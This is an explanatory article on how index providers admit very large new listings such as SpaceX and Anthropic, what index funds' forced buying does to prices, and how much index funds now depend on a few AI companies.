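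Some evidence supports Nasdaq. MSCI and Morningstar don't run stock exchanges, yet they had fast entry long before 2026 and admit companies sooner than Nasdaq does. Nasdaq also made its proposal less generous to companies with small floats after the consultation. But none of the other indexes in the table counts a company at more than the value of its float, and Nasdaq dropped its 10% minimum shortly before a company with a 4.9% float chose to list on its exchange. Nasdaq has a conflict of interest, but these facts don't show that the conflict determined the rule.

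Other index providers have commercial interests too. MSCI discloses that part of its revenue comes from fees based on the assets in funds that follow its indexes. S&P Dow Jones Indices says it separates its commercial staff from the people who decide on index rules.

US regulators have so far left most of these decisions to the providers. In 2022 the SEC asked for comments on whether some index providers should count as investment advisers, which would subject them to stricter legal duties. Providers generally rely on an exemption for publishers. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argued in May that this exemption does not cover publications timed to particular market events, and that S&P had timed its proposals to the coming listings. It called on regulators to revisit the question if S&P adopted the proposals. S&P rejected the main changes, but the same argument could apply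 to Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which went ahead with their own changes.

### Other ways to admit a large company

A longer waiting period gives investors more financial accounts to read and more time to trade insiders' shares, but funds then have to make one much larger purchase. At its June float of $86 billion, SpaceX would have made up about 0.15% of the S&P 500. If its float is worth $500 billion when it joins, it will make up almost 0.9%. More shares will also be available by then, so the larger purchase won't necessarily move the price more.

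A minimum float set as a percentage of a company's shares is simple, but it is a poor measure of whether funds can buy enough shares, as SpaceX's small but very valuable float showed. The dollar tests that S&P and Morningstar now use measure this better. A percentage minimum does give a company a reason to sell more of its shares to the public. But under the old Nasdaq rule, a company with a float of 9.9% was left out of the index and one with 10% had its full weight, so a small change could have forced funds to buy or sell their whole holding.

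If an index added a new company in stages, the price funds paid would not depend on a single day. A fund that bought half its SpaceX shares at the $225 peak and half at the $135 offer price would have paid $180 on average. Its savers would have avoided the risk of buying every share at the peak, but would also have lost the chance to buy them all at the offer price.

FTSE Russell asked investors whether it should add large companies in stages, then decided to add each one in a single step. S&P found general support for increasing a company's float in stages when a lock-up ends, and its committee can now do so. Weighting by float already spreads out some of the buying, since funds start with a small holding and buy more as the float grows.

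Adding a company in stages would work best if the first stage were small and the later ones came after the company had published results and insiders had been able to sell. The index provider would have to announce the dates in advance so that funds could prepare, but other traders would then also know exactly when the funds had to buy.

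## What index funds' buying does to the price, and who pays

Index providers announce which companies they will add and when, so anyone can estimate how much index funds will have to buy. Traders can then buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

### How much the funds have to buy

The basic calculation is short:

*forced demand = money tracking the index × the new company's weight*

Funds and other products that follow the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion. If Anthropic enters the index at a weight of 0.8%, they need to buy about $6.4 billion of its shares. Published estimates range from $4.6 billion in Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026) to $12.7 billion in 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026), with Inquisitr giving $6 billion.

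| Estimate by | Indexes covered | Purchases | Weight this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Nasdaq-100 | $4.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Unnamed market sources | Nasdaq-100 | $6 billion | 0.8% |
| JPMorgan | Nasdaq-100 | $12.7 billion | 1.6% |
| Intropic | All major indexes | $19 billion | n/a |
| Berenberg | All major indexes, first month | over $19 billion | n/a |

中财网 attributes the gap between $6 billion and $12.7 billion to Nasdaq's rule for small floats, which lowers Anthropic's starting weight. But JPMorgan's analyst, Min Moon (金融界, *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发*, 2026), almost certainly took that rule into account, because counting the whole company would give around $25 billion.

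A broader count of the float may explain the gap. Besides the 1,127 million shares in the offering, it could include the 315 million that insiders were free to sell from the first day, the 313 million in the private placement and the 303 million due for release on 15 December. Adding all three would raise the float by 83% and the weight from 0.8% to almost 1.5%. The share price used also matters, because an estimate based on the $83 offer price is almost a third lower than one based on $121.

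The two wider estimates date from just before the listing, and the offering then grew. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* reports that Intropic expected index funds to take about 28% of the shares on offer when Anthropic planned to sell 825 million for up to $64.4 billion. The same proportion of the final offering is 316 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price and $38 billion at the 3 December price. Those 316 million shares are equal to a little over a third of the number traded on Anthropic's first day.

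Nasdaq-100 funds hold only about 5% of the money in US index funds, according to Elm Wealth's *Mega-IPOs and Index Fund Mechanics* (2026). They make up a much larger share of the demand for Anthropic shares because their index counts a small float at three times its actual size, and because S&P 500 funds do not have to buy yet.

### From purchases to prices

If investors agreed on what a share was worth, a large purchase that carried no news would hardly move its price. Holders would sell to the index fund and buy something equally good. In practice, many holders part with their shares only at a higher price, and the resulting rise is called price pressure. Economists often summarise it with a multiplier:

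*percentage price change = multiplier × purchases ÷ market value*

Buying 2% of a company raises its share price by 2% if the multiplier is 1 and by 10% if it is 5.

Studies of individual companies' shares generally put the multiplier near 1, although estimates vary a lot. Whether "market value" means the whole company or its float makes little difference in most of these studies, because nearly all of the companies' shares trade, but it matters a great deal for Anthropic. The table uses a multiplier of 1, the price of $121.04 and a float made up only of the shares in the offering.

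| Index funds' purchases | Price rise, measured against the whole company | Price rise, measured against the float |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| $12.7 billion | 0.8% | 9% |
| $38 billion | 2.4% | 28% |

The right-hand column reflects the mechanism more closely, because an investor under a lock-up cannot sell to an index fund at any price. But it probably overstates the effect, since some insiders are already free to sell, short sellers can supply borrowed shares, and traders who know the date can buy shares beforehand.

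The multiplier is much higher for the stock market as a whole. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that an extra dollar invested in shares raises the market's total value by about $5. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. To see how it can happen, suppose funds own all the shares in an economy, worth $80, plus $20 of bonds, and their rules require them to keep 80% of their money in shares. Savers then give the funds one more dollar. The funds try to put 80 cents of it into shares, but none of them wants to sell, so the price rises until the shares are worth $84, which is 80% of the new total of $105. The shares have gained $4 in value from 80 cents of attempted buying, or $5 per dollar.

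Investors who hold one company's shares can sell them and buy a competitor's, which are a close substitute. The only substitutes for the stock market as a whole are bonds and cash, and many funds are not allowed to hold more of those.

One objection to the estimate is that the number of shares isn't fixed. Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, point out that models of this kind often leave out the fact that companies issue more shares when prices are high. The extra shares absorb some of the demand. It is also hard to separate the effect of investors' purchases on the price from the effect of the news that prompted them, and a mistake there would distort the multiplier.

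In any case, the figure of 5 doesn't apply to an index addition, because a fund that buys Anthropic by selling a little of everything else puts no new money into shares. Its purchases can raise Anthropic's price relative to other shares without raising the market as a whole.

The single-share multiplier also seems to have fallen. Aghaee (2023), in *The Flattening Demand Curves*, studied companies already in an index whose weights changed only because the companies joining and leaving it differed in size. These changes carried no news about the companies studied, so any price movement should come from the funds' trading. Aghaee found that the effect of such trades on prices has shrunk over the past two decades, and attributes this to lower risks for the traders who bet against mispricing.

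### What happened to shares that joined an index

Shleifer provided the classic evidence in 1986, in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* Shares in companies that joined the S&P 500 after September 1976 rose on the announcement, and the gain lasted for at least ten days. It was larger when index funds bought more. Shleifer found no connection between the gains and S&P's credit ratings for the same companies, which is evidence against one version of the explanation that shares rose because joining the index was a mark of quality.

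Later studies measured the effect over longer periods. The first two rows below give averages from Gordon's *Index inclusion boosts stock demand and distorts valuations study finds*. The third comes from research cited in Tasitsiomi's *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (2025), and the last from a study of 3,488 additions and 2,517 deletions summarised by Alpha Architect, an investment firm.

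| Period | Measured over | Average price move against index funds | Reversal in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1983, S&P 500 | Day of the announcement | 2.8% | n/a |
| 1989–1994, S&P 500 | Day after the announcement | 3.1% | n/a |
| 1990–2002, S&P 500 | Five days before entry to one day after | 8.8% | about 4% |
| 2014–2023, ten US indexes | 20 trading days before the change | over 4% | 5.7% |

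The reversal of the price rise matters most for savers, because the fund then loses the extra money it paid to whoever sold the shares. If its purchase raised the price permanently, the fund would have paid more but could also sell the shares for more.

Greenwood and Sammon (2024) found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that the average gain from joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade, even though far more money now follows the index. The gain fell partly because many companies move up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, whose funds have to sell just as the S&P 500 funds buy. In the late 2010s, companies that moved up lost 2.3% on average, while those that joined directly gained 2.2%, according to an earlier version of the paper. SpaceX and Anthropic resemble the companies that joined directly, because no other index fund owned them before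 they first entered an index.

Index changes have also become easier to predict. Traders buy likely additions before the announcement, so part of the price rise comes earlier, and studies that start at the announcement miss it. Index funds still pay the higher price. The 2014–2023 study may still have found a large effect partly because it starts 20 days before the change and partly because it includes indexes of small companies, whose prices move more easily. Prices later fell by more than they had risen, so buying pressure in those 20 days cannot explain the whole fall. Companies often join an index after a strong run in their share price, which may end for reasons unrelated to that buying.

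The price gain from joining the S&P 500 may since have returned. An analysis published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) found a renewed gain in data since 2015 and linked it to individual traders. Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion, according to ETFdb (2025), but found no sign that the shares kept outperforming after joining.

Funds could avoid some of the cost by buying some of the shares shortly before the official date. Tasitsiomi modelled a fund manager and a trader who both know that a share will join an index in ten trading days. A manager who waited until the last day paid several percentage points more than one who bought some of the shares gradually. The model has only one manager and one trader, and its price-impact figures are rough assumptions, so the result is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. Managers also have a reason to wait, because a fund that buys early may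 trail its index.

### When a company joins within days of listing

Most companies in these studies had traded for years before they joined an index. Chris Murray and Marco Sammon (2026) examined a case closer to the AI listings, that of new listings that entered the CRSP indexes after about five trading days. According to Harvard Business School, they used a 2017 change in CRSP's rules to compare fast-tracked companies with others that waited longer. This helps separate the effect of early entry from the usual excitement around a new listing.

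*Mega IPOs and Index Rule Changes* (Culp, Chang and Guldenschuh, 2026) reports that the fast-tracked companies gained 5% more than expected around their entry to the index and lost most of that gain in the following weeks. In *Special treatment for the SpaceX IPO?*, Lamont cites the same study for a larger fall, of as much as 10% in the months after entry. Lamont, who studied Palm's mispricing and now works for the fund manager Acadian, uses this result to argue against the faster rules.

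Murray and Sammon also found that companies raised 6% more money when they could expect to join an index after five days. Buyers in the offering pay more because they know index funds will soon buy the shares. If the same held for Anthropic, about $5 billion of the $93.5 billion it raised would be due to fast entry. Early investors would share in that gain through the shares they still own. Anthropic is far larger than the typical company in the study, though, and the effect could be smaller for a share that so many investors trade.

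Lamont has two further objections to buying so soon. Short selling is difficult in the first days after a listing, so pessimists have little influence on the price. The banks that run an offering may buy shares to support the price during the first 30 days, and the Nasdaq-100's wait of 15 trading days ends within that period.

Lamont's example is VinFast, a Vietnamese carmaker that joined Nasdaq in 2023 by merging with a listed shell company. Only 1% of its shares were available to trade, and their price rose about 700% within days, briefly valuing the company at almost $200 billion. A fund that bought on the fifteenth day would have paid $17.21 for a share that later fell to about $3. Lamont was writing about the rule Nasdaq proposed in February. Under the version it adopted, VinFast would have counted as a company worth at most $6 billion, three times the value of its tradable shares. A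 Nasdaq-100 fund would therefore have bought very little VinFast stock, though it would still have lost most of what it paid.

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked finance economists whether the February proposal would leave index investors measurably better off. Tyler Muir of UCLA expected forced buying to affect prices greatly and benefit insiders, and he saw little harm in waiting a year. Stefan Nagel of Chicago also doubted that savers would gain, because new listings have performed poorly on average, but he noted that fast entry keeps index funds from holding too little of a growing industry. David Thesmar of MIT thought it was acceptable for a company to float a low percentage of its shares if the float was worth enough and traded easily. SpaceX and Anthropic are much closer to meeting that condition than VinFast was.

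### Who sells to the index funds

For each share an index fund buys, somebody else has to sell one or the company has to create one. Sammon and Shim studied who traded with index funds from 2002 to 2021, using quarterly data on every stock in at least one major index. For every extra 100 shares that index funds bought, the companies supplied 64 on average. In quarters when the funds were net buyers, the figure was 95. Other large institutions, such as pension funds and actively managed funds, mostly bought alongside the index funds.

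More than 80% of this supply came from sources other than formal share sales and buybacks, mainly shares that companies gave employees as compensation. Employees sell these shares when the price is high.

The supply in these figures could be causing the demand, because when a company issues shares for its own reasons, index funds have to buy some of them. Sammon and Shim therefore looked at purchases unrelated to the company. For example, if technology shares in a fund do well, savers put more money into the fund, and it has to buy more of every share it holds, including those of a struggling manufacturer. Companies supplied 86 to 88 shares for every 100 bought in this way, so index funds' buying does seem to cause companies to supply shares.

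Critics of the AI listings describe a similar route from insiders to savers. Companies were also about twice as willing to supply shares when their price was high relative to earnings. But the study mostly covers ordinary trading in companies that had been in an index for some time, and additions and deletions made up less than 2% of the sample. Staff who sell some of the shares they receive as pay every quarter also aren't necessarily trying to escape a bubble.

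When index funds were net sellers, companies did not step in to buy. Individuals and small institutions took the shares instead.

If companies tend to issue shares when prices are high and buy them back when prices are low, an index fund that adjusts its holdings to match will tend to buy high and sell low. Sammon and Shim measured this effect in a second study, described by Alpha Architect, which covered US shares from 1981 to 2023. The shares that index funds bought in response to such changes later returned 4 percentage points a year less than the shares they sold. A hypothetical fund that adjusted its holdings once a year instead of every quarter would have earned an extra 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 on $100,000.

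Elm Wealth finds losses of this kind implausible because Vanguard's fund for the whole US market replaces only about 2% of its holdings a year. To lose the 0.5% to 0.7% a year that Elm Wealth takes from the study, the fund would have to lose 25% to 35% of every dollar it traded. The objection has some merit, but the 2% understates the fund's buying. Reported turnover counts only the smaller of purchases and sales, so a fund can use savers' new money to buy a newly listed company without affecting its turnover. The study's own results are a better reason for caution, because they varied from a gain of 0.51 points a year in one decade to a loss of 0.02 in another.

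Savers cannot see the loss by comparing their fund with its index, because the index adds each new company at the same price the fund pays. As Sammon explained in an interview on the Rational Reminder podcast, *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, Vanguard's fund trades about 3,500 stocks and stays within 0.05 percentage points of its index.

### SpaceX before and after it joined the Nasdaq-100

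SpaceX's first weeks look like a textbook case of price pressure:

1. The company sold its shares at $135 and they began trading on 12 June.
2. By the third trading day the price had risen by 50%, to about $200. Hedge funds that specialise in index changes aim to buy at this stage, before the index funds do.
3. Funds that follow Morningstar's total-market index bought after the fifth trading day, and funds that follow other indexes bought over the next few weeks.
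4. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. A graphic in Parekh's newsletter suggests that this required purchases of about $8.5 billion.
5. The price fell by about 15% over the next six trading days. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* attributes this to traders who had bought early and sold to the index funds.
6. By early August the shares were below $135.

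On 3 December, SpaceX was still among the world's most valuable companies, with a market value in the trillions of dollars, according to Inquisitr.

The sequence fits the theory, but nobody can observe how SpaceX's price would have moved without the index funds. Its early surge may have come mainly from enthusiasm about the company and a shortage of shares. Purchases of $8.5 billion were about 7% of the float at $200 a share, so a multiplier of 1 would explain a rise of only 7%. July's fall may also have had other causes, since investors knew that insiders could sell 911.5 million shares in August. If SpaceX behaved like the average company in Murray and Sammon's study, index buying accounts for perhaps a third of the 15% fall.

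A convincing test would compare SpaceX with a nearly identical company that did not join an index, but no such company exists. Researchers instead average over many listings, so that other influences partly cancel out.

Anthropic is the only other case of this size, and its shares have behaved differently. They hit their low on 24 November, total-market funds were due to buy the next day, and the price then rose by almost half. On 3 December the shares gained 8% in the regular session, before Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its index, and only about another 2% afterwards. Investors had little reason to react to the announcement, because Business Standard had reported the likely date more than two weeks earlier. Carsten Hesse of Berenberg expected the longer wait to produce "a slightly less squeezy share price situation" than SpaceX's. The index funds' largest single purchase is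 due on 21 December.

### What it costs a saver with $100,000

Savers can lose money on a newly listed company in two ways. Their index fund may pay a temporary premium because other investors knew it had to buy, or the company may turn out to be worth far less than investors thought. The table uses a 5% fall for the first case and an 80% fall for the second.

| Fund | Weight of Anthropic | Amount invested in it | Loss if it falls 5% | Loss if it falls 80% |
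|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total market, mid-range of Vanguard's forecast | 0.1% | $100 | $5 | $80 |
| Total market, at the 3 December price | 0.19% | $190 | $10 | $152 |
| Nasdaq-100, lower estimate | 0.8% | $800 | $40 | $640 |
| Nasdaq-100, as JPMorgan's figure implies | 1.6% | $1,600 | $80 | $1,280 |

For most savers, then, price pressure on one new company costs less than the fund's fee. Vanguard's total-market fund charges 0.03%, or $30 a year on $100,000. Even if the new company's shares fell 80%, an investor in that fund would lose less than they can on most ordinary days in the stock market. The first and third rows of the table imply that an investor in a Nasdaq-100 fund would lose about eight times as much.

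Suppose a total-market fund bought SpaceX at $200 a share, when the company's float would have made up about 0.18% of the market. A saver with $100,000 in the fund would have held about $180 of SpaceX, and would have lost roughly $60 when the price fell to $135.

Losses that are small for each saver add up to large sums. If index funds buy $38 billion of Anthropic's shares at a price 5% too high, they overpay by about $1.8 billion, which goes to sellers such as hedge funds, employees and investors who bought in the offering. If the shares fell by 80%, savers in index funds would together lose about $30 billion.

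Elm Wealth argues that the whole wave of listings poses little risk to index fund investors. In April it assumed that AI companies and others would sell $280 billion of shares, or 0.4% of the US market. If those shares halved in value, a total-market fund would lose 0.2%, or $200 on a $100,000 investment. SpaceX and Anthropic have so far sold about $180 billion of shares to the public, well below the assumed total.

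This calculation leaves out what index funds buy after the offering. In *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026), Morningstar expects the end of lock-ups to affect index funds more than a company's first entry. If all of Anthropic's shares eventually counted as float at the 3 December price, the company would make up about 2.3% of a total-market fund. A saver with $100,000 would then have $2,300 in Anthropic, and an 80% fall would cost $1,840. The maximum is lower if the index leaves out founders' shares. If the shares fall before most lock-ups end, the fund will buy most of its holding after the fall.

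## How much of an index fund now rests on a few AI companies

A new listing starts as a tiny part of an index fund because so few of its shares are available to trade. The older technology companies make up a larger part because most of their shares are already available. On 18 September 2026, five of them made up 29.4% of a large S&P 500 fund, according to Pensions & Investments (2026).

The table compares their weights there with those in two world indexes, one of large companies and one, the World IMI, that also includes medium-sized and small companies. The figures for both world indexes come from MSCI (2026).

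| Company | S&P 500 fund, 18 September | MSCI World Large Cap, 30 October | MSCI World IMI, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 7.64% | 6.59% | 5.06% |
| Nvidia | 7.37% | 6.13% | 4.71% |
| Alphabet | 5.52% | 2.14% (Class A only) | 1.64% (Class A only) |
| Microsoft | 5.23% | 4.80% | 3.68% |
| Amazon | 3.60% | 3.03% | 2.33% |

The standard MSCI World index, which leaves out small companies, falls between the last two columns, so Apple makes up roughly 6% of it.

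In mid-September, SpaceX was the seventh-largest company in the Nasdaq-100 by market value, at over $2 trillion, but was not among the top 20 by weight, according to 中新经纬's *纳斯达克100指数大消息* (2026). Its weight rose from about 1.28% to 2.82% on 21 September because the first lock-ups had ended. To match the increase, funds with $800 billion in the index would have had to buy about $12 billion of SpaceX shares, more than the $8.5 billion or so they needed when the company joined.

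Insiders had mostly kept their newly freed shares, and the sell-off some investors feared in August did not happen, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX set to get weighting boost in Nasdaq 100 after index rebalance* (2026). Anthropic should start lower, at 0.6% to 1.6%, based on published estimates of index funds' purchases.

### How the Bank of England reached "half"

AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500's market value on 25 June 2026, up from around a quarter at the end of 2022, according to the Bank of England's July report. The Bank took its list of AI companies from the holdings of investment funds that specialise in AI.

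The Bank used the index's June 2026 members for all three dates. Palantir, for example, joined the S&P 500 only in 2024 but counts towards the 2022 figure if it is on the Bank's list. Companies that have since left the index are missing from the 2022 total. Both effects probably make AI's share in 2022 look a little too high, so the actual increase may have been slightly larger.

Hindsight may also affect the list. A fund that specialises in AI today holds companies that have done well out of AI, while a similar fund in 2022 would also have held some that later disappointed. The Bank's figures therefore show how much today's AI companies have outgrown the rest of the index, not how well someone who bet on AI in 2022 would have done.

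The share also depends on which companies count as AI companies. Apple, the largest company in the index, earns most of its money from phones, and Amazon has a large retail business. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together made up 21.7% of the S&P 500 fund in September. Adding Apple brings the total to 29.4%. The whole technology sector, as Pensions & Investments classifies it, made up 44.8%.

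The Bank's half must include many companies outside the top ten, because the ten largest holdings of the same S&P 500 fund made up 36.4% of it five days after the Bank's June calculation (Equibles, *IVV · iShares Core S&P 500 ETF ETF*, 2026). The top-ten share has hardly changed over the past year. It was 39.7% in November 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *S&P 500*, 2025) and almost 40% in September 2026 (Carlson, *It's a Concentrated World*, 2026). An index can become more dependent on AI while the share of its top ten companies stays the same, for instance when smaller chip makers do well.

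### The effective number of companies

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by squaring every company's weight and adding up the results:

*Herfindahl index = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²*

*effective number of companies = 1 ÷ Herfindahl index*

If a fund holds 500 companies at a weight of 0.2% each, its Herfindahl index is 0.002 and its effective number of companies is 500. If one company makes up 90% of a fund and another 10%, the Herfindahl index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2, so the fund is barely more diversified than a single share.

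For the S&P 500 fund in September, the five largest companies contribute:

*0.0764² + 0.0737² + 0.0552² + 0.0523² + 0.0360² = 0.0183*

The other 495 or so add about 0.004, assuming their weights were similar to the April weights in Stock Analysis' *iShares Core S&P 500 ETF (IVV)* (2026). The total is about 0.0225, which gives an effective number of 44, so a fund with 500 companies is about as concentrated as one with equal amounts in 44. The April weights alone give almost the same answer, even though Nvidia's weight was then well above Apple's.

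The MSCI World IMI contains 5,105 companies, but its effective number of holdings is at most 140. This number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights of all holdings, and the six largest alone contribute 0.0072 to that sum.

Both results make the funds look safer than they would be in an AI crash, because the Herfindahl index doesn't account for shares that fall together. If the AI half of the S&P 500 moved exactly like one share, that half alone would contribute 0.5² = 0.25 to the Herfindahl index, and the effective number would drop to about four. Real companies' shares never move exactly together, but Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, so its profits would suffer if they cut their spending on data centres.

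### From weights to losses

A fund's loss is the sum of each holding's weight times its fall:

*fund's loss = w₁ × fall₁ + w₂ × fall₂ + … + wₙ × fallₙ*

If half of the index falls by half and the rest holds its value, the fund loses 0.5 × 50% = 25%. This result depends heavily on which companies count as AI companies.

| Companies that fall by half | Weight | Fund's loss | Loss on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
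| Nvidia | 7.4% | 3.7% | $3,700 |
| Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon | 21.7% | 10.9% | $10,900 |
| The same four and Apple | 29.4% | 14.7% | $14,700 |
| The whole technology sector | 44.8% | 22.4% | $22,400 |
| The Bank of England's AI companies | about 50% | about 25% | about $25,000 |

The same saver would lose about $80 if a new listing with a weight of 0.1% fell by 80%. Vanguard expected Anthropic to start at up to 0.30% of its US growth fund, where the same fall would mean a loss of at most $240. The 7.8% fall in Nvidia's shares on 4 December took about $575 off $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund, based on the company's September weight.

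The 25% figure is a scenario, not a forecast. The loss would be smaller if Apple and Amazon, which have other businesses, fell less than the AI developers, and larger if the rest of the market also fell. If the other half of the index lost 10%, the fund's total loss would be 30%.

How much a saver loses also depends on when they bought. Suppose a fund held $25 of today's AI companies and $75 of other shares at the end of 2022, and the AI shares have since tripled to $75 while the others have stayed flat. The fund is now worth $150, half of it in AI companies. If the AI shares then halve, the fund falls to $112.50. A saver who bought in 2022 is still 12.5% ahead, while one who bought at the top has lost 25%. Anyone who saved a little each month is somewhere in between.

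### How large the new companies could become

SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would matter more to index funds if most of their shares became tradable. The table uses valuations of $2 trillion for SpaceX, $1.62 trillion for Anthropic (its outstanding shares at their 3 December price) and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, with an assumed float of $70 trillion for the rest of the US market.

| Company | Weight with a 5% float | With a 50% float | With an 80% float |
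|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 0.14% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Anthropic | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.35% | 3.4% | 5.3% |

With an 80% float, the three companies together would have a smaller weight in a total-market fund than Apple has in the S&P 500 today. If all three then lost 80% of their value, a saver with $100,000 would lose about $4,200, compared with $280 at a 5% float. That is still much less than the $14,700 the saver would lose if the five established companies lost half their value.

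SpaceX is unlikely to reach the last column soon, because Musk owns nearly half the company and some indexes leave out directors' shares. A total-market fund would have to move about 3% of its money into the three companies as their floats rose from 5% to 50%, even if their prices did not change.

### Do index funds cause the concentration?

Index funds put more money into large companies than into small ones, but this does not necessarily increase the large companies' weight in the index. When a saver puts $100 into an S&P 500 fund, $7.64 goes to Apple and a cent or two to the smallest company, but the fund buys the same fraction of each company's float. If every share price reacts equally to such a purchase, all prices rise by the same percentage and the weights stay the same.

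*Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, argues that index fund buying raises the share prices of the largest companies the most. Suppose index funds buy 1% of every company and push prices too high. To offset this, other investors would have to sell $50 million of a company worth $5 billion, but $50 billion of a company worth $5 trillion. Investors can spread small bets over hundreds of companies so that gains and losses partly cancel out, but nothing else in the portfolio would offset a large loss on a $50 billion bet against one company. They therefore do less to correct the prices of the largest companies.

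In their model, the effect is strongest for large companies that are already overvalued. Investors who have bet against such a company have more at risk as its price rises, so some buy shares to reduce that risk, which raises the price further. This can raise the whole market even when investors only move money from actively managed funds to index funds. Jiang and colleagues also found that after money flowed into S&P 500 funds, the largest companies in the index had the highest returns and the biggest increases in volatility.

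The main rival explanation is faster profit growth. In February 2026, analysts expected profits to grow that year by 23.5% at the seven largest technology companies and by 11.8% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). The seven made up about 34% of the index in April. If profits grew at those rates and investors paid the same multiple of profit as before, their weight would reach 36.3% after a year, even if index funds had no effect on share prices.

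Profit growth alone doesn't show that the concentration is justified, because some of that growth depends on the AI boom. Nvidia immediately records much of what Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon spend on data centres as revenue, while those three companies record the cost gradually. If the spending proves wasteful, profits will shrink.

Still, index funds cannot explain why Nvidia grew so much faster than other companies that were just as large a few years ago, because the funds bought all of them in proportion to their market value. They also cannot explain the high concentration of the 1960s and early 1970s, because Vanguard opened the first index fund for ordinary savers only in 1976. Aghaee finds that index funds' trades move individual prices less than they used to, which is another reason to doubt that the effect is very large. Profits and investors' hopes for AI created the biggest companies'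 lead, and index funds have probably enlarged it.

Many actively managed funds now hold much the same companies as index funds. *Macroscopic properties of equity markets* (2024) found that US stock market value was more concentrated in 2023 and 2024 than at any time since the 1970s, largely because of seven companies. It also found that active funds differed less from the S&P 500 than at any time since 2013. A manager who leaves out Nvidia can fall far behind the index if its shares rise, so many prefer to own it. Savers who switch to active funds to avoid the concentration may still have much of their money in the same few companies.

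### What followed high concentration before

The ten largest companies made up just 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015, according to Carlson. He first wrote about worries over concentration in 2018, and an investor who sold then would have missed most of the boom. He also cites a study by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, which found that the S&P 500's returns were above average while concentration was rising and below average while it was falling.

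That finding is of limited use to savers, because nobody knows in advance when concentration will start to fall. Concentration usually rises because the largest companies are doing well, which also lifts the index. But Mauboussin and Callahan's result suggests that if the AI companies lose their lead, the rest of the index may not make up for it.

Carlson notes that most other large stock markets are more concentrated than the American one. Concentration is therefore not unusual, and a small country with one very successful company can hardly avoid it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have AI suppliers among their largest companies, and the Bank of England found that the AI share of some national indexes had grown a great deal since 2022. British indexes depend much less on AI.

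In the summer of 2000, the Canadian telecoms equipment maker Nortel made up more than a third of the main Toronto index. Over the next two years, its shares lost almost all their value. A fund with 36% of its money in Nortel would have lost almost 36%, even if every other share had held steady. No single company has close to that weight in the S&P 500, but the AI companies together have more.

### Equal weights, caps and wider indexes

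A fund can reduce its dependence on the largest companies by giving every company the same weight, limiting each company's weight, or adding companies and countries. The table applies these methods to the five companies above. In the good case, the five gain 30% and everything else gains 10%. In the bad case, the five fall by half and everything else is unchanged.

| Fund | Weight of the five | Return in the good case | Return in the bad case |
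|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 29.4% | +15.9% | −14.7% |
| S&P 500 with a 5% cap | 23.9% | +14.8% | −11.9% |
| MSCI World IMI | 17.4% | +13.5% | −8.7% |
| S&P 500 with a 3% cap | 15.0% | +13.0% | −7.5% |
| S&P 500 with equal weights | 1.0% | +10.2% | −0.5% |

The figure for the MSCI World IMI is slightly too low because it includes only Alphabet's Class A shares. Each method protects against the bad case but reduces gains in the good one.

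Past returns show how large the difference can be. These figures come from S&P and MSCI, are in dollars and include dividends. S&P launched its equal-weighted index in 2003 and calculated the returns for earlier years retroactively.

| Period | S&P 500 | S&P 500 with equal weights | MSCI World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002, dot-com crash | −38% | −11% | −42% |
| 2008, financial crisis | −37% | −40% | −41% |
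| 2022 | −18% | −11% | −18% |
| 2023–2025, AI boom | +86% | +43% | +78% |

Equal weighting protected savers well in the dot-com crash, when the largest companies were the most overpriced. It did slightly worse than the ordinary index in 2008, when the trouble began with the banks and spread to companies of every size. During the AI boom it has earned half as much as the ordinary index, so an investor who chose it at the start of 2023 has given up large gains for protection that has not yet been needed.

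Equal weighting also costs investors more each year. The largest equal-weighted S&P 500 fund, run by Invesco, charges 0.20%, while an ordinary S&P 500 fund charges 0.03%, according to iShares (2026). On $100,000, that is $200 a year instead of $30. The equal-weighted fund also has to trade much more, because it sells some of its winners and buys more of its losers every quarter.

Only a minority of savers can use equal weighting. The ordinary S&P 500 fund in these examples held $888 billion in late summer, according to Equibles. With equal weights, it would have to put almost $1.8 billion into every company. The smallest company in the index was worth about $5.5 billion in November 2025, so this one fund would own nearly a third of it. Savers also can't all hold less of Apple and Nvidia, because somebody has to own the shares.

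Capping each company's weight is a milder change. With a 5% cap, the fund cuts its holdings of Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft and spreads 5.8% of its money over everything else. A 3% cap roughly halves the weight of the five companies. But some of the freed money goes into other AI companies, such as the chip maker Broadcom, because the cap applies to each company, not the whole industry. A capped fund's return usually falls between those of the ordinary and equal-weighted funds.

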